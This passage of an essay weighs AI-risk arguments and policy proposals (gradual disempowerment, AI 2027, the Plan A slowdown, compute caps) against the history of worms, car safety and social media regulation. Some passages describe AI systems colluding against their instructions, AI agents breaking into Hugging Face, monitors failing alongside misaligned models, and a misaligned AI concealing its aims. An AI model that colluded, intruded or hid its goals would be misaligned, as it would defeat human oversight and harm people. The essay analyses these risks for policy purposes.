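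The accumulative risk that Kasirzadeh describes damages resilience more directly. Her "perfect storm" scenario combines manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations. Each harm reduces society's capacity to deal with the next. Her scenario still ends in a collapse, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a future without one, in which economic growth might look excellent while people lost control. The usual signs of a crisis might therefore never appear.

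Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse, although people also notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise against it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. Conflict over AI could therefore slow the trend or reverse it.

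This is a fair criticism of scenarios in which society slides towards disaster without much opposition. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and they worry that people would lose the means to resist. A strike, for example, works because the employer needs the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the opposition that Jedlička expects would be most effective early, before most people saw a reason for it. Jedlička also thinks that the mere expectation of superhuman AI could cause serious social conflict.

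Gradual disempowerment is an awkward argument for alignment because it could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing AI revenue to support human work. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, since any country that adopted them alone would fall behind the others. They think nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

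### Defenders who rely on the same AI

Institutions that kept their influence would still need tools to defend people, and many of those tools would use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to improve the offence-defence balance by helping defenders adopt AI. The AI Futures Project answers that this does not help if the attacker's and the defender's systems are both misaligned. In the worst ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China use AI systems to defend against each other, but the two systems ignore their instructions and make a deal between themselves.

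The group accepts that defence might work if only some systems were misaligned, since a defender could then use models from several companies. But if those models had the same fault, as Barak's readers feared, the system meant to raise the alarm would fail along with the one it was monitoring. Nobody knows how likely this is, and the group worries that without a concerted effort every powerful system could end up misaligned.

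### Acting on an unproven risk

The AI Futures Project also disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between "speculative" risks, such as catastrophic misalignment, and risks such as nuclear war. It argues that nobody can calculate the risk of nuclear war either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%. The group also points out that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about AI eroding social trust, even though that is far from certain to happen.

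The AI Futures Project's main example is COVID-19. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new virus. "Growthers" looked at how fast it was spreading in Wuhan and expected a pandemic, while "base-raters" thought that very bad outcomes were rare and that the world was hard to model. The growthers turned out to be right. The group concludes that governments should have acted on their best guess at the time, without waiting for proof. It mentions that other scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, but argues that governments shouldn't ignore a danger just because they are very uncertain about it.

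The group admits that it is partly guessing at Narayanan and Kapoor's advice, because they never explicitly tell governments to ignore speculative risks. The two want resilience measures that would still help if their own view of AI were wrong. COVID-19 differs from misalignment because forecasters in March 2020 had rising case numbers to extrapolate from. The virus had also already spread too far to contain, so preparing for it then would have meant stocking up on masks, tests and hospital beds. The example is therefore a good argument for acting early, but not specifically for prevention at the source.

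### What prevention would involve

Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, so the main proposals for prevention try to gain time to find out. Scher and colleagues propose the most restrictive one, an international agreement led by the United States and China to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing AI. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Developing the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would cover new models of that size. Inspectors would track AI chips, and nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site.

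These limits would not last without restrictions on research. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below the level that requires monitoring. The draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable. By the draft's estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so intelligence services, interviews and whistleblowers could help detect violations. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project.

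Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would sacrifice useful technology, hurt the AI industry, end the American lead and expose secrets to inspectors. It could also give governments new powers that they could abuse. They consider the present race worse in this respect too, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. They argue that governments would not accept even a 10% chance of human extinction from any other technology. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that nobody has a sound basis for that number.

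The main objection to such an agreement is political. Its proponents admit that governments don't currently want one, and they suggest building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency. The agreement would also have to last for decades, and a small chance of collapse each year adds up, just as the chance of failure does for downstream defences that face one new threat after another.

The AI Futures Project proposes slowing AI development without stopping it. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments follow what the group calls Plan A. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, superintelligence arrives in 2040, but would have arrived in 2030 without government action. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The United States and China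 would jointly control new AI chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides could inspect. The group estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to give its owner a decisive advantage.

The two governments would then raise a common limit on AI capability, pausing in the mid-2030s at systems about as capable as the most gifted people. For several years, those systems would work on alignment inside guarded data centres, constantly monitored by people and by AI from other companies and countries. Plan A therefore relies on control for AI at the level of the best humans and on alignment for more capable AI. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helped write the plan, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model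 weights", the parameters that make up a model.

Alexander also explains that the group would not wait much longer because arms-control agreements tend to break down, and better chips and algorithms would eventually allow small groups to train dangerous systems. But Plan A has a major drawback. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. State payments replace lost wages, creating the dependence on the state that Kulveit and colleagues warn about. Plan A might solve the alignment of individual systems while speeding up gradual disempowerment.

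Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that inspections can show that a country has cheated but don't give it a reason to stay in the agreement. He adds that many of the necessary monitoring systems do not exist yet. Other critics find the plan too permissive. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader argued that if researchers remain free to publish, somebody may discover an algorithm that makes superintelligence possible on modest hardware. One of the planners answered that restricting what researchers say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. But he called Plan S, a stricter alternative the group also describes, a serious proposal that might be better. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend a much more limited approach in which the two countries exchange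 technical advice and avoid anything like an arms-control deal.

Some people in the industry also want to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that countries cooperate globally. The news agency ANI reported that month that Anthropic had committed to the first of these steps and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had promised to match it.

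Evaluators inside a company could warn outsiders about a dangerous system, but they would not slow the company down. Any slowdown would have to come from the other two steps, and companies that took them would lose sales and possibly their lead over rivals that did not. ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had already delayed a model over safety concerns. A company can hold back on its own, as OpenAI did for a time after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. But its competitors can then use the pause to catch up, which coordination is supposed to prevent.

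### Where the two camps agree

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in *Asterisk* with Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. They agreed that alignment is unsolved and that tests often miss misalignment, so alignment must not be the last or only line of defence. They wrote that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. They also agreed that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions.

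They also agreed that everything would change with strong AGI, meaning AI that can do almost everything the best humans can do in thought and coordination, faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expected AI to behave like a normal technology. If strong AGI arrived within a decade, it would not be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this unlikely, because they expected strong AGI to require long experience in the real world. They said their framework might still be useful if strong AGI came more gradually, but that the end of that process would be too far away to plan for. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates.

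The two sides still disagree about whether other controls could make up for a failure of alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is helpful and other controls will help manage AI's effects. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland accept this for weaker systems, but they expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they think developers must solve alignment for strong AGI. If they are right, slow progress could be misleading, because controls might work for years and then fail at a level of capability nobody had identified in advance.

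## Internet worms and software flaws

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the defence of the internet against worms more often than any other success. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone opening a file or clicking on a link. On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the first worm to cause widespread trouble, a program of 99 lines. The internet then linked about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities and research laboratories. Morris's worm entered computers through two flaws in common software and by guessing passwords, and it kept copying itself until the machines became extremely slow.

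Newspapers reported 6,000 infected computers. According to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), an investigation by the audit office of the US Congress, this figure came from applying an estimated 10% infection rate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly thought the number was between 1,000 and 3,000, and put the losses between $100,000 and $10 million. The worm destroyed nothing, although experts told GAO that a few changes to the program would have let it erase files.

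Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who distributed a widely used version of the Unix operating system, posted corrections, or patches, within two days. Most sites were clear of the worm by the end of that week. But people had improvised the whole response. Users did not know whom to tell, and many sites protected themselves by disconnecting from the internet, which also cut them off from repair instructions. On 14 November the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Communications of the ACM. It had five staff and more than 100 specialists on call. DARPA (1988) announced it as a prototype for similar teams elsewhere.

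CERT could tell people about a patch, but it had no authority to make them install it. Within weeks of the worm, intruders broke into several sites through a different flaw, although Berkeley had sent out a patch for it in October. Mitre, a research corporation, had patched many of its computers but missed the one the intruders entered. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had patched the computers that ran Berkeley's software, but the maker of its other computers had not yet supplied a fix. GAO also noted that publishing a patch shows intruders where the flaw is, so they may exploit it before everyone has installed the patch.

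### The worms of 2001 to 2004

Twelve years later, attackers were still exploiting flaws faster than defenders patched their computers. In June 2001 a security company announced a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. A worm called Code Red began to exploit the flaw on 12 July. It spread slowly at first because a programming mistake made every infected machine try the same list of addresses. A corrected version appeared on 19 July, 23 days after the patch, and infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours.

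Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red*, tracked whether owners patched their infected machines. The worm's author had set it to stop spreading at midnight and start again on 1 August, and the press gave the expected return unprecedented coverage. From 24 July the researchers tested 10,000 of the infected machines each day. In the week before the worm came back, the number of patched machines rose by only about 1.5% a day. The patched share jumped from 32% to 64% only after the second outbreak began. Many of the machines belonged to home users and small businesses, and the researchers suspected that some were office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server. The networks with the most machines infected at the same time belonged to Microsoft.

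Slammer, which appeared on 25 January 2003, spread far faster because the whole worm fitted into a single small packet of data, which an infected machine could send out without waiting for a reply. It reached more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000 in all, according to Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) in *Inside the Slammer Worm*. Microsoft had released a patch about six months earlier. Slammer carried no instructions to do damage, but its traffic overloaded networks. Airlines cancelled flights, cash machines failed, and an emergency call centre near Seattle lost its data-entry terminals. Network operators began to block the traffic within an hour, by which time the worm had infected nearly every machine it could. The researchers concluded that people could not respond quickly enough to such a worm and that defences would have to be automatic.

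In August 2003, almost a month after Microsoft patched the flaw it exploited, the Blaster worm attacked home and work Windows computers. Bailey, Cooke and colleagues (2005), in *The Blaster Worm*, put the number of infected systems at 100,000 or more. Microsoft's records of people using its clean-up tool suggested at least 8 million, according to TechSpot's *Blaster worm could have infected over 8 million PCs*. Blaster's author also programmed it to attack a Microsoft site that distributed the repair by flooding it with traffic. The worm was still circulating two years later. In eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*, the security researcher Jose Nazario blamed the many people who still ran the original version of Windows XP and installed no updates.

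Nobody knows what all this cost. The figures that newspapers quoted most came from consulting firms. Computer Economics' *Malicious Code Attacks Had $13.2 Billion Economic Impact in 2001* estimates that worldwide losses rose from $0.5 billion in 1995 to $17.1 billion in 2000, with the Love Bug, an email virus, causing about half of the 2000 total. The firm's estimates for 1999 to 2003 add up to $66 billion. InformationWeek's *Losses From Viruses Reach 5-Year High Swell* reports that the firm attributed $4.75 billion in 2004 losses to the MyDoom worm and $3.5 billion to the Sasser worm.

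Cashell, Jackson and colleagues (2004), in *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks*, warned the US Congress against relying on such figures because the firms producing them sold security services, kept their methods secret and extrapolated from limited data. Computer Economics estimated that SoBig, a 2003 worm, caused $1.1 billion in losses, while its British competitor Mi2g estimated $30.9 billion. The estimates are still a useful guide to the rough size and kind of losses. Of the $2.6 billion that Computer Economics attributed to Code Red, $1.1 billion went on cleaning and inspecting machines and $1.5 billion was lost working time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Code Red cost $2.6 billion worldwide*. Businesses could absorb these losses. Cashell and colleagues thought that short, limited attacks would do little harm to the economy as a whole, and that being able to restore systems quickly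 might matter almost as much as keeping attackers out.

### Repairing software before the attack

Microsoft had begun to change its priorities before Slammer. In January 2002 Bill Gates, its chairman, told employees to fix security problems rather than add features when they had to choose. The company then halted most new work on Windows for about two months while its developers took security training and searched existing code for flaws, but they missed the one that Blaster exploited the following year.

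The change that mattered most to ordinary users was Service Pack 2, a free update to Windows XP released in August 2004. It turned on the system's firewall, which blocks incoming connections that the computer has not requested. Microsoft had originally shipped Windows XP with the firewall off. With it on, a worm like Blaster could not reach the flaw from the internet even if the owner had never installed the patch. Service Pack 2 also pressed users to turn on automatic updates, so that they no longer had to hear about a flaw, find the patch and decide to install it. Code Red had shown how few people would do that unprompted. GAO had described the problem of uninstalled patches soon after the Morris worm, which spread sixteen years before Service Pack 2.

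Worms continued to spread, and from late 2008 Conficker infected millions of Windows computers, again through a flaw that Microsoft had already patched. But defenders were also finding more flaws before attackers did. In 1995 Netscape, which made an early web browser, began paying outsiders who reported flaws. Mozilla adopted such "bug bounties" in 2004, Google in 2010 and Microsoft in 2013. Someone who discovers a flaw can often sell it to criminals or to a government that wants to spy. A bounty usually pays less, but it is legal, and the developer learns about the flaw in time to fix it.

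Developers also automated the search for flaws. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program enormous numbers of malformed inputs and records which ones make it crash. Google started a free fuzzing service for open-source software in December 2016. Five months later, it was running 10 trillion test inputs a day on 47 projects and had found more than 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential security flaws (Chang, Arya and colleagues, *OSS-Fuzz*, 2017). By May 2025, Google's *OSS-Fuzz* had helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. Most of the vulnerabilities were found before language models could have contributed much, since Google had already counted 10,000 by August 2023, when it announced fuzzing with AI. The totals overstate the danger somewhat, because many bugs that fuzzers find could let an attacker crash a program but not steal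 anything from it.

### Who gains from a tool that finds flaws

Anyone could use a fuzzer to find software flaws, and the best fuzzers were free to download. Attackers and defenders therefore had the same capability, which makes fuzzers a good test of the offence-defence balance. An attacker who finds a flaw first can break into every machine that has it, but a developer who finds it first can send one correction to millions of users at almost no extra cost. The attacker then can't use the flaw against anyone who has installed the correction.

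Developers were also better placed to search for flaws. They had the original code, while an attacker often had only the finished program, and they could test a new version before releasing it. Access to the code mattered in 1988, when Livermore could only wait for the manufacturer because it lacked the code for its other machines. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor add that defenders funded most of the development of bug-finding tools. They argue that these tools had outperformed people for years before AI models could find flaws, and that society coped without restricting them.

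Attackers had their own advantage because they needed only one flaw. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws and an attacker has an independent 5% chance of finding each. The attacker has a 99% chance of finding at least one. If the developer has already fixed 80 of them, that chance is still 64%, and it falls to 23% only when the developer has fixed 95. Defenders therefore had to search constantly rather than occasionally, and they needed firewalls and backups for the flaws they missed.

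The balance between attackers and defenders can also change over the life of a single flaw. Before anyone knows about it, neither side benefits. Once the developer publishes a patch, attackers can study it to learn what it repairs, so users are in more danger than before until they install it. Automatic updates shortened that period, which probably helped defenders as much as any tool for finding flaws.

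### Conditions that helped the defenders

Worms came often enough for people to learn from them, and they were easy to notice. Computers infected with Code Red tried to connect to so many random addresses that researchers could count the infected machines by watching a block of unused addresses. Engineers could take a copy of the worm apart and see which flaw it exploited. Nobody had identified Slammer's author when Moore, Paxson and colleagues published their analysis, but that did not delay the repair, because defenders only needed to know which flaw to fix.

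The damage was also recoverable. Restarting a computer removed Code Red, although an unpatched machine could catch it again within minutes. People could do almost nothing during Slammer's ten minutes, but they had months to prepare for the next worm. They could learn between attacks only because no attack did lasting damage on a large scale.

Some of that was luck, because the Morris worm and Slammer carried nothing designed to destroy data. Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson estimated that a deliberately destructive worm that infected 50 million computers might cause $50 billion in damage, or more than $100 billion under slightly higher assumptions (Redmond Channel Partner, *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion*, 2004). Moore, Paxson and colleagues worried that if Slammer had stopped spreading after ten minutes, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or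 days, and the worm could have stayed dormant on many machines for later use. Defenders can learn much less from a hazard that behaves like this, and a misaligned AI system that concealed its aims would be closer to the dormant worm than to Code Red.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the transition was painful. For a short time the balance was "completely upset", and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think government action to improve cybersecurity could plausibly have reduced the harm in those years.

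Whether this success counts as prevention depends on whether one looks at the attacks or the software flaws. Patches, firewalls and backups did not stop people from writing worms, so they were downstream defences against attackers. But much of the improvement came from removing flaws, often before anyone had exploited them. For a software company, that is prevention at the source of the weakness, though not at the source of the attack.

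Well-patched software would hinder a misaligned AI system as much as it would a human intruder, but the methods that improved software are hard to apply to an AI system's goals. A fuzzer only has to detect that a program has crashed, and everyone agrees that a crash is a fault. An AI system with an unintended goal, however, may run smoothly and produce work that looks correct.

### WannaCry

Fixing a flaw also protects only those who install the new version. On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a tool, obtained from the US National Security Agency, for exploiting the flaw. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, attackers used the tool to spread WannaCry, a worm that encrypted a computer's files and demanded payment to unlock them.

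Britain's National Health Service (NHS) was among the victims. That October, the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, reported that the attack had disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and infected 595 family doctors' practices. The auditors estimated that the NHS cancelled about 19,000 appointments, and in five areas patients had to travel further for emergency treatment. The government later put the cost at £92 million. It could have been higher, but a security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, noticed that the worm checked for a particular web address before it spread. He registered the address, and the worm stopped spreading.

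The health service's digital agency had told trusts to install the patch in March and again in April. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so the fix was available. Automatic updates had solved this problem for most home users, but large organisations often switch them off to test each update first, because an update that disables a scanner or a records system can also harm patients. GAO had heard similar explanations in 1989. System managers were often researchers doing the job part-time, some did not trust new versions to be free of errors, and some sites did not know who their system managers were.

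## Cars and social media

Seat belts, like software patches, protect only the people who use them, and American cars had belts for years before most drivers wore them. Even so, deaths per mile driven in the United States have fallen by four fifths since 1966. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor regard transport as a field in which safety rules work, and contrast it with social media, where companies have arguably neglected safety and regulators have been slow to act. Cars and social media both spread gradually, and governments regulated them only after harm appeared.

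Narayanan and Kapoor explain the difference partly by attribution, which means tracing a harm to its cause well enough for someone to act on it. When a vehicle fails, investigators can usually find out why, and the company's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still dispute how much harm social media does. The other explanation is that engineers and governments have spent more than a century working out transport standards.

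### From blaming drivers to designing cars

In the early decades of motoring, people did not hold manufacturers responsible for safety. A crash usually had an obvious culprit, such as a drunk or careless driver, so safety campaigns focused on better driving. The long-run trend seemed to support this approach. The national death rate fell from 24.08 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1921 to 4.92 in 1961, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). The rate then rose to 5.50 by 1966, when 50,894 people died, compared with 36,285 in 1961.

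In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which criticised carmakers for designing dangerous cars such as the Chevrolet Corvair. He also blamed the federal government for lax standards that, according to ABC 17 News, "required drivers to be perfect to avoid an accident". The following year Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the federal government set safety standards for new vehicles, and the Highway Safety Act, which supported state programmes to improve roads and driving. By 1968 new cars had to have seat belts.

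William Haddon, a public health doctor, became the first head of the new federal safety agency. He thought crashes injure people by transferring energy to their bodies faster than they can withstand. A car at 60 miles an hour carries four times as much energy as the same car at 30, but injuries depend most on how abruptly the people inside stop. If a driver's chest goes from 30 miles an hour to zero within 5 centimetres, as it might against a rigid steering column, the deceleration is about 180 times the force of gravity. If the driver makes the same mistake and has the same crash, but a belt and a crumpling bonnet let them stop over 50 centimetres, it is about 18 times, which a healthy adult can usually survive.

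*Energy damage and the Ten Countermeasures Strategies* (Haddon, 1973) sets out ten ways to reduce such losses. The table gives a road example of each, in the order used in *Tools to Assess and Reduce Injury Risk (Part 1)*.

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Never create the hazard | Make the journey by train |
| 2. Reduce the amount of it | Lower the speed limit |
| 3. Prevent its release | Fit brakes that keep a car from skidding |
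| 4. Change how fast or where the energy spreads | Spread the force of a crash with belts and airbags |
| 5. Separate people from it in space or time | Build footpaths away from the traffic |
| 6. Put a barrier in between | Install guardrails |
| 7. Change its basic qualities | Pad the dashboard |
| 8. Make people more resistant to damage | Strengthen bones and muscles |
| 9. Counter the damage already done | Send an ambulance quickly |
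| 10. Stabilise, heal and rehabilitate | Provide surgery and physiotherapy |

The top of the list is prevention at the source, and the rest is mostly resilience. Baker and Haddon, in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, stressed that injuries can be reduced even when accidents cannot be prevented. But Haddon did not think the later strategies were always enough. The more energy there is relative to what people can withstand, the earlier in the list the remedy has to come. If no known measure could cope with the energy once it escaped, the only option would be to prevent its build-up or release. The argument for aligning a superintelligence before anyone relies on it is similar. A car crash is a much milder case, so road safety could draw on the whole list.

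### Belts, airbags and crash tests

Putting seat belts in cars achieved little until people wore them. In 1984, New York became the first state to require people to wear them, and other states followed. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a study for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, found that the risk of death in the average car fell gradually over half a century, with one abrupt drop between 1984 and 1988, when millions of people started using the belts already in their cars. By 2012, 86% of people wore them.

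NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2017 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2019) estimates that seat belts saved 14,955 lives in 2017 and frontal airbags saved 2,790, and that another 2,549 people would have lived if everyone had worn a belt. Unlike belts, airbags protect people who do nothing, but they save fewer lives.

Crash tests dealt with a different problem: buyers could not tell in a showroom how well a car would protect its occupants, so carmakers gained little from spending money on safety. NHTSA began to publish crash-test results in 1979 and turned them into star ratings in 1993. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund and Haddon once led, started its own tests in 1995. Its first test crashes 40% of a car's width into a barrier to imitate a head-on collision between two cars that have drifted partly out of their lanes. IIHS's *Lives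 saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* estimates that the improvements carmakers made in response saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. The institute was judging its own programme, but it compared only cars that already had the equipment federal rules required, which excluded some of the gains those rules might explain.

### How much safer the roads became

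The following U.S. figures come from the FHWA record, except those for 2025, which come from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026).

| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1972 | 55,600 | 4.41 |
| 1980 | 51,091 | 3.35 |
| 1990 | 44,599 | 2.08 |
| 2000 | 41,945 | 1.53 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
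| 2021 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 |
| 2025 | 36,640 | 1.10 |

If the 1966 rate had still applied in 2024, about 181,000 people would have died that year. The pandemic reversed several years of improvement, but deaths have fallen again since 2022. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) reports a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026.

The rate was already falling before the 1966 laws, by about 3.2% a year between 1921 and 1966. It fell by about 2.6% a year between 1966 and 2024. These figures therefore do not show what the laws achieved, and someone who looked only at the trend might conclude that federal regulation made no difference.

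Kahane avoided this problem by examining crashes instead of the trend. In 82 evaluations since 1975, NHTSA had compared cars of the same model built just before and just after the manufacturer added a safety feature. Kahane estimated that of every 1,000 drivers killed in head-on crashes in cars with 1960 technology, energy-absorbing steering columns would have saved 121. Modern belts would have saved 42% of the remaining 879, or 369 people, and airbags about a quarter of the 510 still left, or roughly 129. Combining such estimates with records of fatal crashes, he calculated that vehicle technology saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012.

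Over that period the death rate for people in cars and light trucks fell by 81%. Safer vehicles alone would have cut it to 44% of its original level, and everything else, including better roads, faster medical care and an ageing population of drivers, to 43%. Multiplying the two gives the remaining 19%, so each contributed about half. Carmakers added some safety features before the law required them, so regulation accounts for only part of the vehicles' half. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) attributes 63% of the net benefits of these technologies to federal requirements.

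The world as a whole has done less well. WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026) reports that 1.16 million people died on the roads in 2025. The death rate has fallen by 21% since 2011, but the number of deaths has fallen by only 9%, according to iRAP's *Road deaths fall by 9% globally*.

### Learning from deaths

The United States learned how to make cars safer by tolerating a very large number of deaths, which supplied the evidence. The FHWA figures add up to nearly 1.5 million deaths between 1900 and 1965, before any federal vehicle standards, and about 2.6 million since. If a feature prevents 12% of deaths in one kind of crash, the effect can be detected in data from thousands of crashes but not from ten.

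Even after 1966, the improvement took decades. Kahane points out that it takes several years to show that a new feature works, more years for manufacturers to build it into every new car, and many more for people to replace their old ones. Nine years after the laws passed, technology had cut the risk in the average car by less than 10%.

The country could learn slowly from car crashes because no crash could stop it from learning more. However terrible a crash was for the people in it, investigators, engineers and lawmakers could still examine the wreck. Crashes were also mostly independent of each other, so a bad year did not make the next year's crashes harder to study. People could learn from a misaligned AI system in the same way only while its failures remained recoverable.

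### Why social media is harder

Police record when and where a fatal crash happened. The harms that people blame on social media, such as anxiety, poor sleep and poor body image, build up over months and have many other possible causes. Unhappy teenagers may also spend more time online, so a link between unhappiness and time online does not show which came first.

Social media companies hold most of the information that could settle the question. Outsiders can buy a car and crash-test it, but they cannot see what a platform recommended to a particular teenager or how long she watched. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave journalists internal research about Instagram's effects on teenage girls that independent scientists had never seen. Companies also change their recommendation systems constantly, so researchers have no stable versions to compare, as they do with a car's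 model years.

Competition made matters worse on social media. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely more heavily on recommendations. Safety ratings gave car companies something to compete on besides price and style, but nobody publishes a comparable rating for social media feeds, and it is not obvious what one would measure.

Studies on both sides report small average effects. In a 2019 analysis of surveys covering more than 350,000 adolescents, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of roughly 0.06. The result is a good reason to doubt that screens are the main cause of teenage unhappiness, but the analysis covers television and games as well as social media, and an average can hide serious harm to a minority.

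The evidence for harm separates cause from effect more clearly. Facebook opened to American colleges one group at a time from 2004. In a 2022 paper, Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students at colleges that already had it with students at colleges that did not yet, and found that its arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. In an earlier experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, adults who gave up Facebook for four weeks in 2018 reported that their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. But neither study included younger teenagers, and the Facebook of 2004 had little in common with an endless feed of short videos.

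An effect of this size is almost invisible in one person but can matter across a population. Suppose that 10% of 10 million teenagers would be ill enough to need treatment without social media, and that social media shifts everyone toward illness by 0.085 standard deviations. The proportion would rise to about 11.6%, or nearly 160,000 more teenagers. For any one of the 1.16 million who are ill, the chance that social media made the difference is only about 14%, so neither a doctor nor a parent could pick out the extra cases.

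### Rules without a measure of success

Governments have begun to act without waiting for scientists to agree. Since December 2025, Australia has required large platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that fail to do so face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, but children and parents face no penalty. The rule is precautionary, and in Haddon's terms it separates people from the hazard without changing the hazard.

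Counting closed accounts will be easier than telling whether teenagers are better off. Australia introduced the age limit everywhere on the same day, so researchers can't compare Australian teenagers who are subject to the law with others who aren't. Some children will also get around the limit and have good reason to hide it. The government would have learned more if it had started with a few states, as Facebook started with a few colleges.

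In the United States, families, school districts and state governments have sued Meta, TikTok and other companies. Many of these cases are about design features, such as endless feeds and autoplaying videos, because a 1996 law protects platforms from most claims over what their users post. Like Nader, the plaintiffs blame the product instead of the person using it. A civil claimant normally has to show that the product more likely than not caused the injury, and an average effect like the one above is far from enough to show that. Juries can also consider one person's history and the company's own documents, which a lawsuit can force it to hand over.

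The European Union has done the most to address the lack of data. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers access to data for studying risks to society. This access is the closest thing social media has to the crash records that car safety depended on, though it does not protect anyone directly.

### Attribution or a century of practice

Narayanan and Kapoor do not say which of their two explanations matters more, and comparing only two technologies cannot settle it, because roads have both easy attribution and long practice while social media has neither. The history of roads does show that visible harm was not enough to make governments act. In 1926 everyone could see that a crash had killed someone, but people blamed the driver, and it took another forty years for the law to treat the car's design as something that could have prevented the death.

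WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026) states that 92% of road deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries, which have around 60% of the world's vehicles. These countries therefore have nearly eight times as many deaths per vehicle as rich countries. Jamaica Gleaner's *Road deaths declined globally since 1990 except in poorer countries* (2026) describes a study that found they had seen little of the improvement since 1990. Part of the gap comes from how people travel, because motorcyclists and pedestrians are more exposed than people in cars. Crashes are just as visible in poorer countries and the engineering knowledge is public, but safer roads and vehicles also need money, and rules need officials who can enforce them.

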